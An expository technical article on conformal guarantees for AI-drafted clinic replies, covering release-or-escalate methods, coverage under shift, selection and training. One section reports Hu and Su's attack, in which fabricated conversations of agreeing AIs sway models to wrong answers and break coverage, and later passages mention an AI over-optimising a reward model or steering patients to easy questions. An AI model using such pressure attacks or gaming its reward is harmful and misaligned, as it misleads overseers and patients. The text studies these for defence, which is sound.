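*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the standard formula can be improved somewhat. The improvement uses *e-values*, which average at most 1 if the assumptions hold, so a large e-value is evidence against those assumptions.

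The formula fails if a stricter setting can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever $\alpha$ the clinic chose. The clinic would run into this problem if it tried to limit the share of bad replies among those it sends. If it sends three replies and one is bad, the share is a third, but raising its standard could hold back one of the good replies and increase the share to a half. One remedy is to replace each loss by the highest value it takes at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can be very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) look for guarantees that handle such losses directly.

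## Releasing some outputs and sending the rest to a person

The clinic probably cares most about the share of bad replies among those it sends, an error rate that the standard formula for conformal risk control can't handle. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) instead takes a whole batch of outputs and picks some to release as they are. The rest go to *escalation*, where a person or a stronger judge takes over. The method guarantees a bound on the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of released outputs that are unacceptable.

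### From judged drafts to a list for release

The clinic starts with drafts that a clinician has already judged and splits them at random. On one part it trains a predictor of acceptability, which can be as simple as a logistic regression on a few features, such as how closely several drafts of the same reply agree. The other part is the calibration set. The predictor scores every calibration draft and every new draft, and each new draft $j$ gets a p-value:

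$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{i : A_i \le c,\ \hat{A}_i \ge \hat{A}_j\}}{n+1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of calibration drafts, $A_i$ is the clinician's score for calibration draft $i$, $c$ is the score a draft must exceed to be acceptable, and $\hat{A}$ is the predictor's score. To get the new draft's p-value, the clinic counts the unacceptable calibration drafts that the predictor rated at least as highly as the new one, adds 1, and divides by $n+1$. By the rank argument, the chance that a new draft is unacceptable and also gets a p-value of $t$ or less is at most $t$.

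A fixed cutoff on the p-values isn't enough. If the clinic sent every draft with a p-value of 0.05 or less, up to 500 bad drafts could go out in an average month of 10,000. That might be tolerable if it sent 9,000 drafts but not if it sent 600. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule, published in 1995, ties the cutoff to the number released. With $m$ new drafts and a target of $\alpha$, the clinic sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds

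$$k^* = \max\left\{k : p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha k}{m}\right\},$$

and releases the first $k^*$ drafts. If no $k$ meets the condition, it releases nothing.

Suppose the clinic has 99 calibration drafts, five new drafts and a target of 20%:

| $k$ | p-value | Bad calibration drafts rated at least as highly | Limit ($0.20 \times k/5$) | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.08 | Yes |
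| 3 | 0.09 | 8 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.20 | 19 | 0.16 | No |
| 5 | 0.50 | 49 | 0.20 | No |

The third draft is the last one within its limit, so the clinic releases three drafts and a clinician reads the other two. At a cutoff of 0.12, on average at most $5 \times 0.12 = 0.6$ bad drafts among the five would pass, which is 20% of the three released. This is only a sketch of the proof, because the cutoff itself depends on the p-values. The full proof accounts for that dependence and requires each new draft to be exchangeable with the calibration drafts, whatever the other new drafts are. With a target of 10% the clinic would release two drafts, with 5% only one, and with anything lower none.

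Whether a draft goes out depends on the others in its batch. If the last p-value were 0.18 instead of 0.50, the largest of the five would be 0.20. That equals the fifth limit, so all five drafts would go out. The clinic would now release the draft with a p-value of 0.20, which it held back before, though nothing about that draft has changed. The gap-seeking cut-off was hard to defend to patients for the same reason.

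A small calibration set also forces the clinic to release either a large share of its drafts or none. With 99 calibration drafts, no p-value can be below 0.01. For a month of 10,000 drafts and a target of 2%, $k$ must then be at least 5,000, so the clinic releases at least half the month's drafts or none. With 999 calibration drafts, the minimum $k$ falls to 500.

The guarantee is an average over batches, and a batch with nothing released counts as having no errors. Suppose a faulty update makes every draft unacceptable, in both the calibration set and the new batch. Every released draft is then an error, but the clinic can still meet a 20% target while releasing drafts in one batch out of five.

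### What the method released in tests

Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions, using two older language models. Each run had 500 new questions and between 100 and 2,000 reference questions with known answers. They used 70% of the reference questions to build the predictor and 30% for calibration. They counted an answer as acceptable if its wording overlapped enough with the known answer. Averaged over 500 runs, the error rate among released answers was at or below every target they tried, from 5% to 95%.

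How much the method released depended heavily on the model. With a 5% target, it released about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which got roughly a quarter of the questions wrong, and almost nothing from OPT-13B, which got about half wrong. For LLaMA, that means the method released around 200 of the 500 answers and sent 300 to a person, though more than half of those 300 were acceptable.

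A few hundred reference questions were enough, and adding more helped only slightly. At the clinic, judging 500 drafts would take 25 hours. A simpler method, asking the model how likely its answer is to be right and releasing the answer if it gives at least 95%, exceeded the target error rate because the models were overconfident. It also released fewer of the acceptable answers.

The second test used reports a model wrote from chest X-rays. A report counted as acceptable if it agreed with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings, as extracted by software. The error rate again stayed within the target over 500 runs, and 500 reference reports were again enough. The method released a smaller share of the acceptable reports than of the acceptable trivia answers, which Gui and colleagues attribute to a harder task and a model with limited training. Their criterion is lenient for medicine,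 since a report could miss a collapsed lung and still pass. A clinic would have to choose a criterion it would accept for its own patients.

### Judges, robots and worst cases

Other methods also decide when an AI should hand over, but they bound different quantities.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had AI judges decide which of two answers people would prefer. A judge gives a verdict only if its confidence clears a threshold. They measured confidence by prompting the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the results. If these simulated people disagree, confidence is low. A cheap model judges first, and a more expensive model is used only if the cheap one isn't confident enough. If no model is confident enough, the comparison gets no AI verdict.

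They set the threshold on 500 comparisons that people had judged, using a calculation like the one for random checks. For each threshold, they counted the confident verdicts that people disagreed with and computed an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. They started from the strictest threshold and stopped loosening it when the bound exceeded the limit, which avoids trying many thresholds until one meets the limit by luck.

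This procedure should give a threshold that meets the target for at least 90% of possible calibration sets, whereas Gui and colleagues bound only the average. On real chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, the judges gave verdicts on 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing the threshold from GPT-4's observed agreement, without the upper bound, met the target in only 54% of splits.

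*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal sets to decide when a robot should ask for help. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model writes four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. The conformal threshold removes the unlikely options. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. The clinic's AI could do the same when a patient who takes two medicines asks whether to stop "it" before an operation.

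A task with several steps breaks exchangeability, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treated a whole task as one case, scored it by the step where the model gave the correct action the lowest probability, and calibrated on 400 scenarios. In 50 trials of sorting food on a table, the robot chose a correct plan 76% of the time, close to the 75% target, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help in 92% of the trials.

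In an office kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were correct, against a target of 85%, and it asked for help in 67% of tasks. It completed only 76% of the tasks because it could not always carry out its plans. The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out whatever it plans and the person always gives the right answer when asked.

This guarantee limits the failure rate across all tasks, including those where a person helped. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33% of tasks. If all the failures fell within that 33%, the robot could fail nearly half the time when it acted alone and still meet the overall limit of 15%. Nothing suggests that the failures were that concentrated, but a clinic worried about replies that nobody reviews should bound the error rate on those replies directly.

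An error rate also treats every bad reply as equally bad. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead bound the average harm in the worst cases. Their main measure is the conditional value at risk:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 F^{-1}(p)\, dp$$

Here $F^{-1}(p)$ is the level of harm that a share $p$ of cases don't exceed. With $\beta = 0.9$, the formula gives the average harm in the worst 10% of cases. Suppose 98% of the clinic's replies do no harm and the other 2% do harm of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average harm over all replies is 0.018, but over the worst 10% it is 0.18.

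For each calibration message, the AI writes many replies, and both people and an automatic scorer rate the harm of each. The method removes replies that the scorer rates above a threshold, and counts the message as being as harmful as the worst reply left. It picks the loosest threshold that keeps an upper bound on the CVaR within the limit. In use, the AI can keep writing replies until one passes. If a tenth of its replies to a message pass, it will need ten attempts on average. For some messages no reply may ever pass, so the clinic would have to cap the attempts and hand the message to a clinician. The method counts a missing reply as harmless, which is only reasonable if the clinician gets to the patient with chest pain quickly.

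Chen and colleagues tested the method on toxic language, with 10,000 prompts and 40 replies to each from a small Llama model. A standard toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it served as the automatic scorer. They used 60% of the prompts to set the threshold. With limits between 0.15 and 0.35 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the average over the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of cases stayed within the limit. The method needed fewer attempts when the scorer agreed more closely with the stand-in ratings (rank correlations ran from 0.57 to 0.78). The guarantee for the most efficient version of the method holds only as the number of calibration prompts grows without limit, but two more cautious versions have guarantees for any number.

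To see how much the guarantees differ, suppose the AI handles 6,000 of the month's 10,000 drafts alone and sends the other 4,000 to a person. The first three methods use a limit of 5%, and the last limits average harm in the worst 10% of cases to 0.15.

| Method | What it bounds | What the clinic could see within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues | Expected share of bad drafts among those released | 300 bad replies in an average month, and more in some months |
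| Jung and colleagues | Wrong verdicts among the drafts the AI judges | 300 wrong verdicts, some of which hold back good drafts |
| Ren and colleagues | Failures among all cases | 500 failures, possibly all among the 6,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | Average harm in the worst 10% of cases | 150 replies with the greatest possible harm, if no others do any |

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that conformal methods for language models can't be given a general ranking from weak to strong, because they differ in what they measure and decide.

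### How many cases go to a person

Some escalation is unavoidable if the AI makes more errors than the target allows. Let $\mu$ be the share of outputs that are bad and $w$ the share withheld. A perfect predictor would withhold only bad outputs, leaving $\mu - w$ bad ones among the $1 - w$ released. Meeting a target of $\alpha$ therefore requires

$$w \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha},$$

a limit that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits to Kotte. If 10% of the clinic's drafts are bad and the target is 2%, at least 8.2% must go to a person. Tightening the target to 1% raises this only to 9.1%.

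Real predictors are far from perfect, and for them a tighter target costs much more. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, measured this for seven small models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Their method bounds the error rate among released answers in much the same way as Jung and colleagues bound disagreement. As a measure of doubt, they sampled ten answers to each question and checked how much the meaning varied. The table gives the share of questions escalated for three of the models, with the least that a perfect predictor would escalate in brackets:

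| Model | Errors with no escalation | 20% target | 10% target | 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 0% (0%) | 13.5% (7.6%) | 33.9% (12.4%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 12.6% (8.9%) | 39.2% (19.0%) | 60.9% (23.3%) |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 35.4% (18.4%) | 86.8% (27.4%) | 95.9% (31.3%) |

If the clinic's AI behaved like the Llama model, clinicians would spend 196 hours a month on escalated drafts at a 10% target and about 305 hours at 5%. With the Vicuna model and a 10% target, they would spend 434 hours, which would save little or no time over reading every draft. A current frontier model would make fewer errors and presumably escalate less, but a clinic would also want a target well below 5%.

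The quality of the predictor matters separately from the quality of the answers. Qwen2.5-3B made fewer errors than the Llama model (about 24%), but its uncertainty scores were worse at picking out the errors when the target was strict. With a 5% target, it escalated 82% of questions, and in 34 of 100 random data splits no threshold met the target. The other methods also decided fewer cases on their own when the models were weaker or the target was stricter. When Ren and colleagues replaced the robot's language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain option letters, requests for help rose from 67% to 86% of tasks at the same target. When Jung and colleagues removed GPT-4 from their set of judges, the share of comparisons left without a verdict rose from 22% to 32%. In a test where the calibration answers came from different chatbots, raising the required agreement from 80% to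 90% increased that share from 28% to 68%.

For Vicuna at the 5% target, only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. The guarantee allows this average to exceed the target because finding no threshold counts as a success. When a target is very hard to meet, the few calibration sets that seem to meet it are likely to be the lucky ones. The experiments also applied the full error allowance to each threshold, whereas the proof divides it among all the thresholds tried. A clinic that gets a usable threshold after months of failure should check it on fresh drafts before trusting it.

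A better predictor reduces escalation without changing the AI's answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, built one from a model's internal activity, measuring how strongly the model's stored knowledge changed the answer as the answer formed. On six sets of questions, their predictor gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 53% to 71% for a standard measure based on the probability of the text. Under their abstention method, 75% of the released answers were correct on average. But building the predictor took 80% of their labelled questions, and they used only 10% to set the threshold.

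Their method also lets the clinic start from its staffing. Suppose clinicians have 200 hours a month, enough to read 4,000 drafts, so the AI has to release a share $s = 0.6$. If $c$ of the $n$ calibration drafts are acceptable, and the threshold keeps at least a share $q$ of acceptable drafts, the bound is

$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{released}) \ge \frac{q}{s + 1/(n+1)} \cdot \frac{c}{n}.$$

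With 999 calibration drafts, 90% of them acceptable, and $q = 0.65$, at least 97.3% of released drafts should be acceptable. However, the proof treats the 90% as exact when it is an estimate. If the true figure were 88%, the same calculation would give 95.2%.

An AI can also try to fix a draft before escalating it. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives a guarantee for workflows in which one AI writes an answer, another checks it, and the first can revise it using the feedback. An organisation has experts judge a limited number of pilot cases, then uses the same cases to find which delegation rules meet its quality standard and to choose the one that automates the most work. The guarantee holds even if the checker's scores are unreliable. The clinic could, for example, let its AI revise a draft twice and escalate it only if the checker still objects.

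Sometimes only the patient knows the missing information. *Conf-Gen* (2026) extends conformal risk control to generative AI and includes earlier task-specific methods as special cases. It applies the approach to whether a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions and whether an AI agent's output is correct. A clinic could use a guarantee about clarifying questions to have its AI ask which medicine a patient means before drafting a reply, which might spare a clinician from guessing.

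The drafts that reach a clinician are likely to be harder than average. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each of 600 comparisons. On average, 90% of the judges sided with the majority when the AI had given a verdict, but 82% did when it had abstained. Three minutes may therefore be too little time for each escalated draft. If each took five minutes, the 196 hours in the Llama example would become 327.

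## When conformal guarantees stop holding

The conformal guarantees available to the clinic hold on average across all kinds of drafts, and they assume that new drafts are exchangeable with those already judged. The averaging can cause harm even when that assumption holds.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the clinic's prediction sets miss the clinician's verdict on 5% of drafts, as planned. Of the month's 10,000 messages, 1,000 come from parents asking about a child's medicine. If the sets are wrong on 500 of those 1,000 drafts and right on the other 9,000, the overall error rate is still 5%, but the error rate on drafts about children's medicine is 50%.

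A *marginal* guarantee limits only the overall rate. A *conditional* guarantee would apply to each case given its features $x$:

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{(marginal)}, \qquad P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{(conditional)},$$

where $Y$ is the right answer and $C(X)$ the prediction set. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25.

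No method can give a useful conditional guarantee without further assumptions. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that if a method's conditional guarantee holds for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every $x$, except values common enough to recur exactly. The doctor could then say almost nothing about how the drug will work. No earlier patient had exactly this patient's features, so the data can't rule out that this patient will respond quite differently from similar patients. By the same reasoning, almost every draft's set would have to include each of the clinic's three verdicts at least 95% of the time, however implausible the verdict.

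Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, a 5% limit on the error rate in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. A crude way to get this is to run the ordinary method with a limit of 0.5%. Even if all the errors fall in one such group, its error rate is at most 5%. They proved that no method does much better, since any method with this guarantee produces intervals at least 95% as long, on average, as the shortest possible intervals with 99.5% coverage. To protect every group as large as its 250 messages about blood thinners, the clinic would need a limit of 0.125%. That takes at least 799 judged drafts, or 40 hours, and many of the resulting sets would probably contain all three verdicts.

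The clinic can do better if it names the groups it cares about. The simplest method, *Mondrian* conformal prediction, sets a separate threshold for each group using judged drafts from that group. A 5% limit needs at least 19 drafts per group, and a reasonably stable threshold needs a few hundred. For blood thinners, the clinic might have to read most of a month's drafts to set a threshold for later months.

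Mondrian groups can't overlap, so a child on blood thinners has to go in one group or the other. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow overlaps. For a list of groups $\mathcal{G}$ and $n$ calibration cases, the coverage in each group $G$ is between

$$1-\alpha \quad \text{and} \quad 1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)}.$$

With ten groups and 9,999 judged drafts, coverage for the children would be between 95% and 96%. With 999 drafts, coverage would still be at least 95%, but the upper limit would exceed 100%, so the sets could be far too cautious. A randomised version gives exactly 95% in both cases. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to groups that depend on the right answer as well as the input, such as children's drafts that a clinician would discard.

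None of this protects a group that nobody thought to name. A reward model used alone has the same weakness, since it can be 95% accurate on held-back pairs overall but only 50% accurate on a tenth of them. The clinic can also test the reward model group by group, but only for groups it has thought of.

### When the mix of messages changes

Suppose that 10% of August's messages were about flu, and that the sets missed the clinician's verdict on 28% of flu drafts and 8% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 10%. If 40% of November's messages are about flu, the same threshold gives an error rate of 16%, even though the AI is no worse at answering any particular message.

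Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each judged case a weight $w(x)$, which is how much more common such cases are now than when the clinic collected its verdicts. For a new case $x$, judged case $i$ then counts for

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

of the total, instead of $1/(n+1)$. In November each flu draft has a weight of 4 and every other draft a weight of 2/3. The clinic sets its threshold where the weighted share of scores above it is 10%, counting the new draft's own share as above the threshold.

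The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on a few drafts with large weights. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. If the clinic has 200 judged drafts, 20 of them about flu, this gives $200^2/400 = 100$, so the weighted drafts are about as informative as 100 unweighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a target of 90%. After they changed the mix of test cases, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 82.2% of them. Weighting with the true ratios raised this to 90.8%, and weighting with estimated ratios gave 91.0%. To estimate the ratios, they trained a classifier to tell the new cases from the old ones, which requires many new cases but no new verdicts. If the classifier gives a draft a probability $\hat{p}$ of being from November, the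 draft's weight is $\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})$.

That dataset had five numerical features, and free text is much harder. Wang and colleagues, who built conformal scores from language models' internal states, argue that similar wording is often a poor guide to a model's reliability. They report that their scores give smaller prediction sets at a similar error rate, especially when the subject changes, but they don't claim that a better score restores the guarantee.

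Weighting also fails if the right answers change or if a kind of message appears that could not have occurred before, and November's drug recall causes both.

Rare groups are a further difficulty. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration data but 1% of new cases, so its weight is about 21. Some earlier bounds in effect divided the size of the calibration set by 21. Pournaderi proves a bound that depends mostly on the average weight among the 5% of new cases with the largest weights, which is 5.2 here. With 10,000 judged drafts, this is like having about 1,900 rather than 480. But only about five of the drafts would come from the group itself, and because the group is 1% of new cases, all of its prediction sets could be wrong without exceeding a 5% limit on errors.

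Setting thresholds for named groups also helps when the mix of cases changes. If the clinic has a valid threshold for flu drafts and another for the rest, the error rate stays within the limit whatever the mix of the two, as long as the distribution of drafts within each group doesn't change. Gibbs and colleagues treat protecting groups and handling such shifts as one mathematical problem.

A reward model also becomes less accurate on unfamiliar messages, and on its own it has no error limit that the clinic could use to detect the problem. The clinic could use the same weights to estimate the reward model's accuracy in November, under the same assumptions.

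### When the message stays the same but the score moves

Weighting assumes that the AI would score the same case the same way as before. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, show how other AIs can make this assumption false. They calibrated four small open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, with a coverage target of 90%. They then showed the models the same questions along with a made-up conversation in which several other AIs all gave the same wrong answer.

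Coverage fell to 74%, but it rose slightly above 90% when the made-up AIs disagreed with one another or all gave the right answer. Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities into a single predictor and looked at questions where its confidence was low but the sets still usually contained the right answer. Coverage on these questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%. An attacker who didn't know the right answers could instead target only the 10% of questions on which the predictor was least confident, cutting coverage on them from 92% to 52% while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

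At the clinic, this might happen if staff calibrated the drafting AI on patients' messages alone and later let it read notes from a triage bot and a pharmacy bot. One mistaken note that both bots repeat could be enough. Smaller sets would then be misleading because they would look like confidence. Hu and Su tested a rule that acts when the set contains one answer and otherwise asks a person. Among questions where the other AIs had changed the predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the rule acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, it did so 71% of the time. These models are well behind the current frontier, so the rates may not carry over to newer ones, but greater size did not prevent the problem in this experiment.

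Weighting can't fix this, because the questions are the same, so every weight is 1. The clinic could treat the other AIs' comments as part of the input, but an attacker can keep changing them, so there is no stable ratio to estimate. Calibrating each model separately still left three of the four well below 90%.

Recalibrating on questions with the wrong comments attached did restore 90% coverage, by enlarging the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system then acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when nobody was pressuring it, and sent the rest to a person. This recalibration also requires knowing which questions are under attack, and someone who knew that could remove the comments instead. Hu and Su leave a practical defence to future work. Until there is one, they suggest choosing models that seldom change their answers under such pressure, and not letting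 a system act alone on a one-answer set if other AIs can influence it.

The study didn't test reward models. A reward model that read the bots' notes could presumably be swayed in the same way. One that saw only the patient's message and the draft would be harder to sway, but it would still have to catch the worse drafts that the AI writes after reading the notes.

### Picking the best-scoring draft

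The clinic can break exchangeability itself, even if its messages don't change and no one attacks the system. Suppose it calibrates on single drafts, then has the AI write eight drafts for each message and sends the one with the highest score. Suppose also that 1% of drafts contain a wrong dose but read so well that they score higher than every correct draft. With one draft per message, 1% of patients get such a reply. With eight it is $1-0.99^8$, or 7.7%, and with 64 it is 47%. A score threshold doesn't filter out these drafts, because they score highest.

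*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives an exact formula for the change. If $F$ is the share of the AI's drafts for a message that score below a given draft, picking the best of $N$ makes that draft $N F^{N-1}$ times as likely to be returned. For $N = 8$, a draft at the top becomes eight times as likely, and a median one a sixteenth as likely. This is usually good for patients, because most high-scoring drafts deserve their scores. But a few don't, and verdicts on single drafts provide little evidence about those.

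Recalibrating on selected drafts restores the guarantee if the clinic selects them exactly as it will in use. For each of 199 calibration messages, the AI writes eight drafts, the scorer picks one, and a clinician judges that one. This still takes 10 hours of a clinician's time, although the AI has to write 1,592 drafts. The guarantee in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) likewise requires the same procedure to produce the returned answer and its score in calibration and in use. If the clinic later moves to 16 drafts or updates the scorer, it will need new verdicts from a clinician.

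Choosing which messages to answer automatically causes a similar problem. Suppose the clinic uses sets with a 10% error limit and sends every draft whose set is just {send}. If 9,000 of 10,000 sets contain all three verdicts, those sets can't be wrong. The other 1,000 could then all be {send} and all be wrong without exceeding the limit. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) found a similar pattern in drug discovery, where about 90% of the sets were uninformative at a 90% target. It proposed bounding the error rate among the selected cases instead, as Gui and colleagues later did for language models.

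To get valid sets for the drafts it selects, the clinic can compare each draft with judged drafts that the same rule would have picked. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) tested this kind of calibration on drug-property prediction, where it gave valid coverage for top-ranked candidates and ordinary conformal prediction did not. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) extends the principle to a series of filters, each calibrated on cases that passed the earlier ones. A clinic might run a dose check, then a tone check, then a final score, but few judged drafts may reach the last stage.

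A reward model used alone is at least as vulnerable to this problem, because picking the highest-scoring output is the mildest form of over-optimisation. Recalibrating on the highest-scoring outputs works only because a clinician judges them, so the clinic would get the same protection if a clinician checked the outputs its reward model picks.

### Putting conformal quantities into training

Training the AI to score well goes further than selection, because the drafts keep changing as it learns. Once training stops, the clinic can calibrate on fresh drafts from the finished AI, and the ordinary guarantee then applies to its later drafts. Several recent methods instead use conformal quantities during training, and it is less clear how much of the guarantee still holds for them.

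In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that a preference between two unreliable answers has little value. They build conformal sets with 50% and 80% coverage and weight each comparison by which sets its two answers fall in. They then apply these weights when training a reward model, or when training the AI directly. Across three models and three datasets, this raised scores from an AI judge by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100 compared with the same training without weighting.

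The method may well be useful for handling noisy comparisons, but it doesn't limit the error rate of what the trained AI writes. The coverage guarantee applies only to the prediction sets, for answers like those in the calibration data, and training changes the answers. Even before training, with the 100 calibration examples that Chen and colleagues used per dataset, a nominal coverage of 80% could easily be anything from 72% to 87% in practice. An AI can also still over-optimise a reward model trained on these weighted comparisons.

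*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates as the AI trains, because the coverage theorem holds for a fixed AI. The AI writes several answers to each mathematics problem and learns from which ones are right. It stops when the conformal set contains a single answer, which saved it from writing 49% to 70% of the answers at about the same final accuracy. The method periodically resets the thresholds using fresh answers from the current AI, and adjusts the permitted error rate to what the AI can do. When the AI can solve only about 40% of the calibration problems, the permitted error rate is about 65%. A rate that high is reasonable for saving computation but useless for deciding what to send a patient.

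Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models*, include the change in the bound itself. They use recent training data to set a band, outside which an answer's influence on the next update is restricted. The chance that a new score falls outside the band is at most

$$\alpha + 2\varepsilon_t + 2D_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ measures how far the stored scores differ from the distributions they came from, and $D_t$ measures how far the distribution has moved since. With a target of 10% and a drift of 0.05, the bound is at least 20%. It concerns the size of training steps and not the quality of answers, but it shows how quickly drift can use up a guarantee.

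The clinic could also limit how much training changes the AI. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't predict how the world will respond to a new AI but can compute how likely the old and new versions are to write any given reply. The ratio of these probabilities gives the weights that are hard to estimate when patients cause the shift. If 1% of the old AI's replies are bad and no reply becomes more than five times as likely, at most 5% of the new AI's replies are bad.

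Judged replies from the old AI can often justify a looser cap. Estimating the risk for many caps and picking the loosest that looks safe favours caps whose risk happens to be underestimated. Prinster and colleagues therefore start from the old AI's behaviour and loosen the cap only while every setting tried so far stays within a cautious limit. The AI then discards some of its proposed replies at random so that the rest stay within the cap. In their biomolecular design tests, a moderate limit on risk sometimes improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work. The guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same.

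A reward model has no such cap of its own, and the usual KL penalty limits only the average change.

### When replies change the next messages

The AI's replies help determine which cases it will receive, because patients respond to them. If the replies are vague, more patients write back confused, and if the AI answers long messages more fully, patients learn to write long ones.

*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) studies a simple version. Researchers measure some proteins, train a model on the results, and use it to propose new proteins to test. The new proteins depend on the old data, so the old and new proteins aren't exchangeable, but the relationship between a protein and its properties stays the same. Because the researchers know how their algorithm turns data into proposals, they can calculate the weights.

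Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction can in theory handle any pattern of dependence. In general, though, the calculation has to consider every order in which the cases could have arrived, and 20 cases have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders. The paper derives practical versions for particular situations in which an AI chooses its own data. The clinic's situation is harder because nobody has a formula for how a patient's next message depends on the last reply.

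The clinic could instead treat a patient's whole conversation as one case, much as Ren and colleagues did with a robot's whole task. Clinicians would judge complete conversations held with the same AI that the clinic will use. A reply can then affect later messages in its own conversation without breaking exchangeability, as long as patients don't influence one another. Judging a conversation takes longer than judging a draft, and one bad reply may make the whole case count as a failure.

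The same shift affects a reward model trained on earlier conversations, and using that model to train the AI can make the shift worse. If the clinic rewards the AI for its total score over a conversation, the AI could learn to steer patients towards questions that are easy to answer well. A fixed conformal threshold creates no such incentive unless someone trains the AI against it. But it goes out of date as patients' habits change, so the clinic has to keep collecting verdicts and adjusting the threshold.

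## Judging cases as they arrive and retraining

The clinic can use a steady supply of verdicts to retrain its AI as well as to adjust a threshold. In 2021 Christiano argued that such retraining deals with distribution shift when the stakes are low, meaning that any small number of decisions matters very little. When flu arrives in November, an AI trained on August's messages may give some patients poor answers for a few days. Clinicians judge those answers, the clinic retrains the AI on their verdicts, and the answers improve. Nobody has to foresee the flu or work out in advance what a good reply about it would be.

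### How far a retrained AI can fall behind

Christiano compared the retrained AI with an aligned one, which behaves as the clinic wants from the start. Let $T$ be the number of decisions and $\rho$ the largest loss one decision can cause if an aligned AI makes all the later ones. Let $k$ be the delay before retraining, so that the AI making decision $t+k$ has learned from every case up to $t$. The aim is to keep the total regret, which is how much worse the retrained AI does than the aligned one, to $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$, or about $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$ per decision. Ignoring constants, a delay of 100 decisions gives an average regret of $0.1\rho$ after a million decisions and $0.01\rho$ after a hundred million. The clinic would take over eight years to reach a million decisions and over 800 to reach a hundred million, but an AI serving a thousand such clinics would reach a hundred million in ten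 months.

Whether $0.1\rho$ is acceptable depends on $\rho$. If the worst possible reply sends someone to the wrong room and wastes ten minutes, the gap is one minute per patient. If a reply can kill, the same bound permits 100,000 deaths in a million replies.

The proof replaces the AI's decisions with aligned ones, a single decision at a time. Let $W_t$ be the value of the whole period if the real AI makes the first $t$ decisions and an aligned AI makes the rest. Then $W_0$ is the value with an aligned AI throughout, $W_T$ is the value the clinic actually gets, and

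$$W_0 - W_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (W_{t-1} - W_t).$$

Each term is the loss from one decision by the real AI when all later decisions are aligned, so it is at most $\rho$. The clinic therefore needs an AI that scores well on each decision as it comes.

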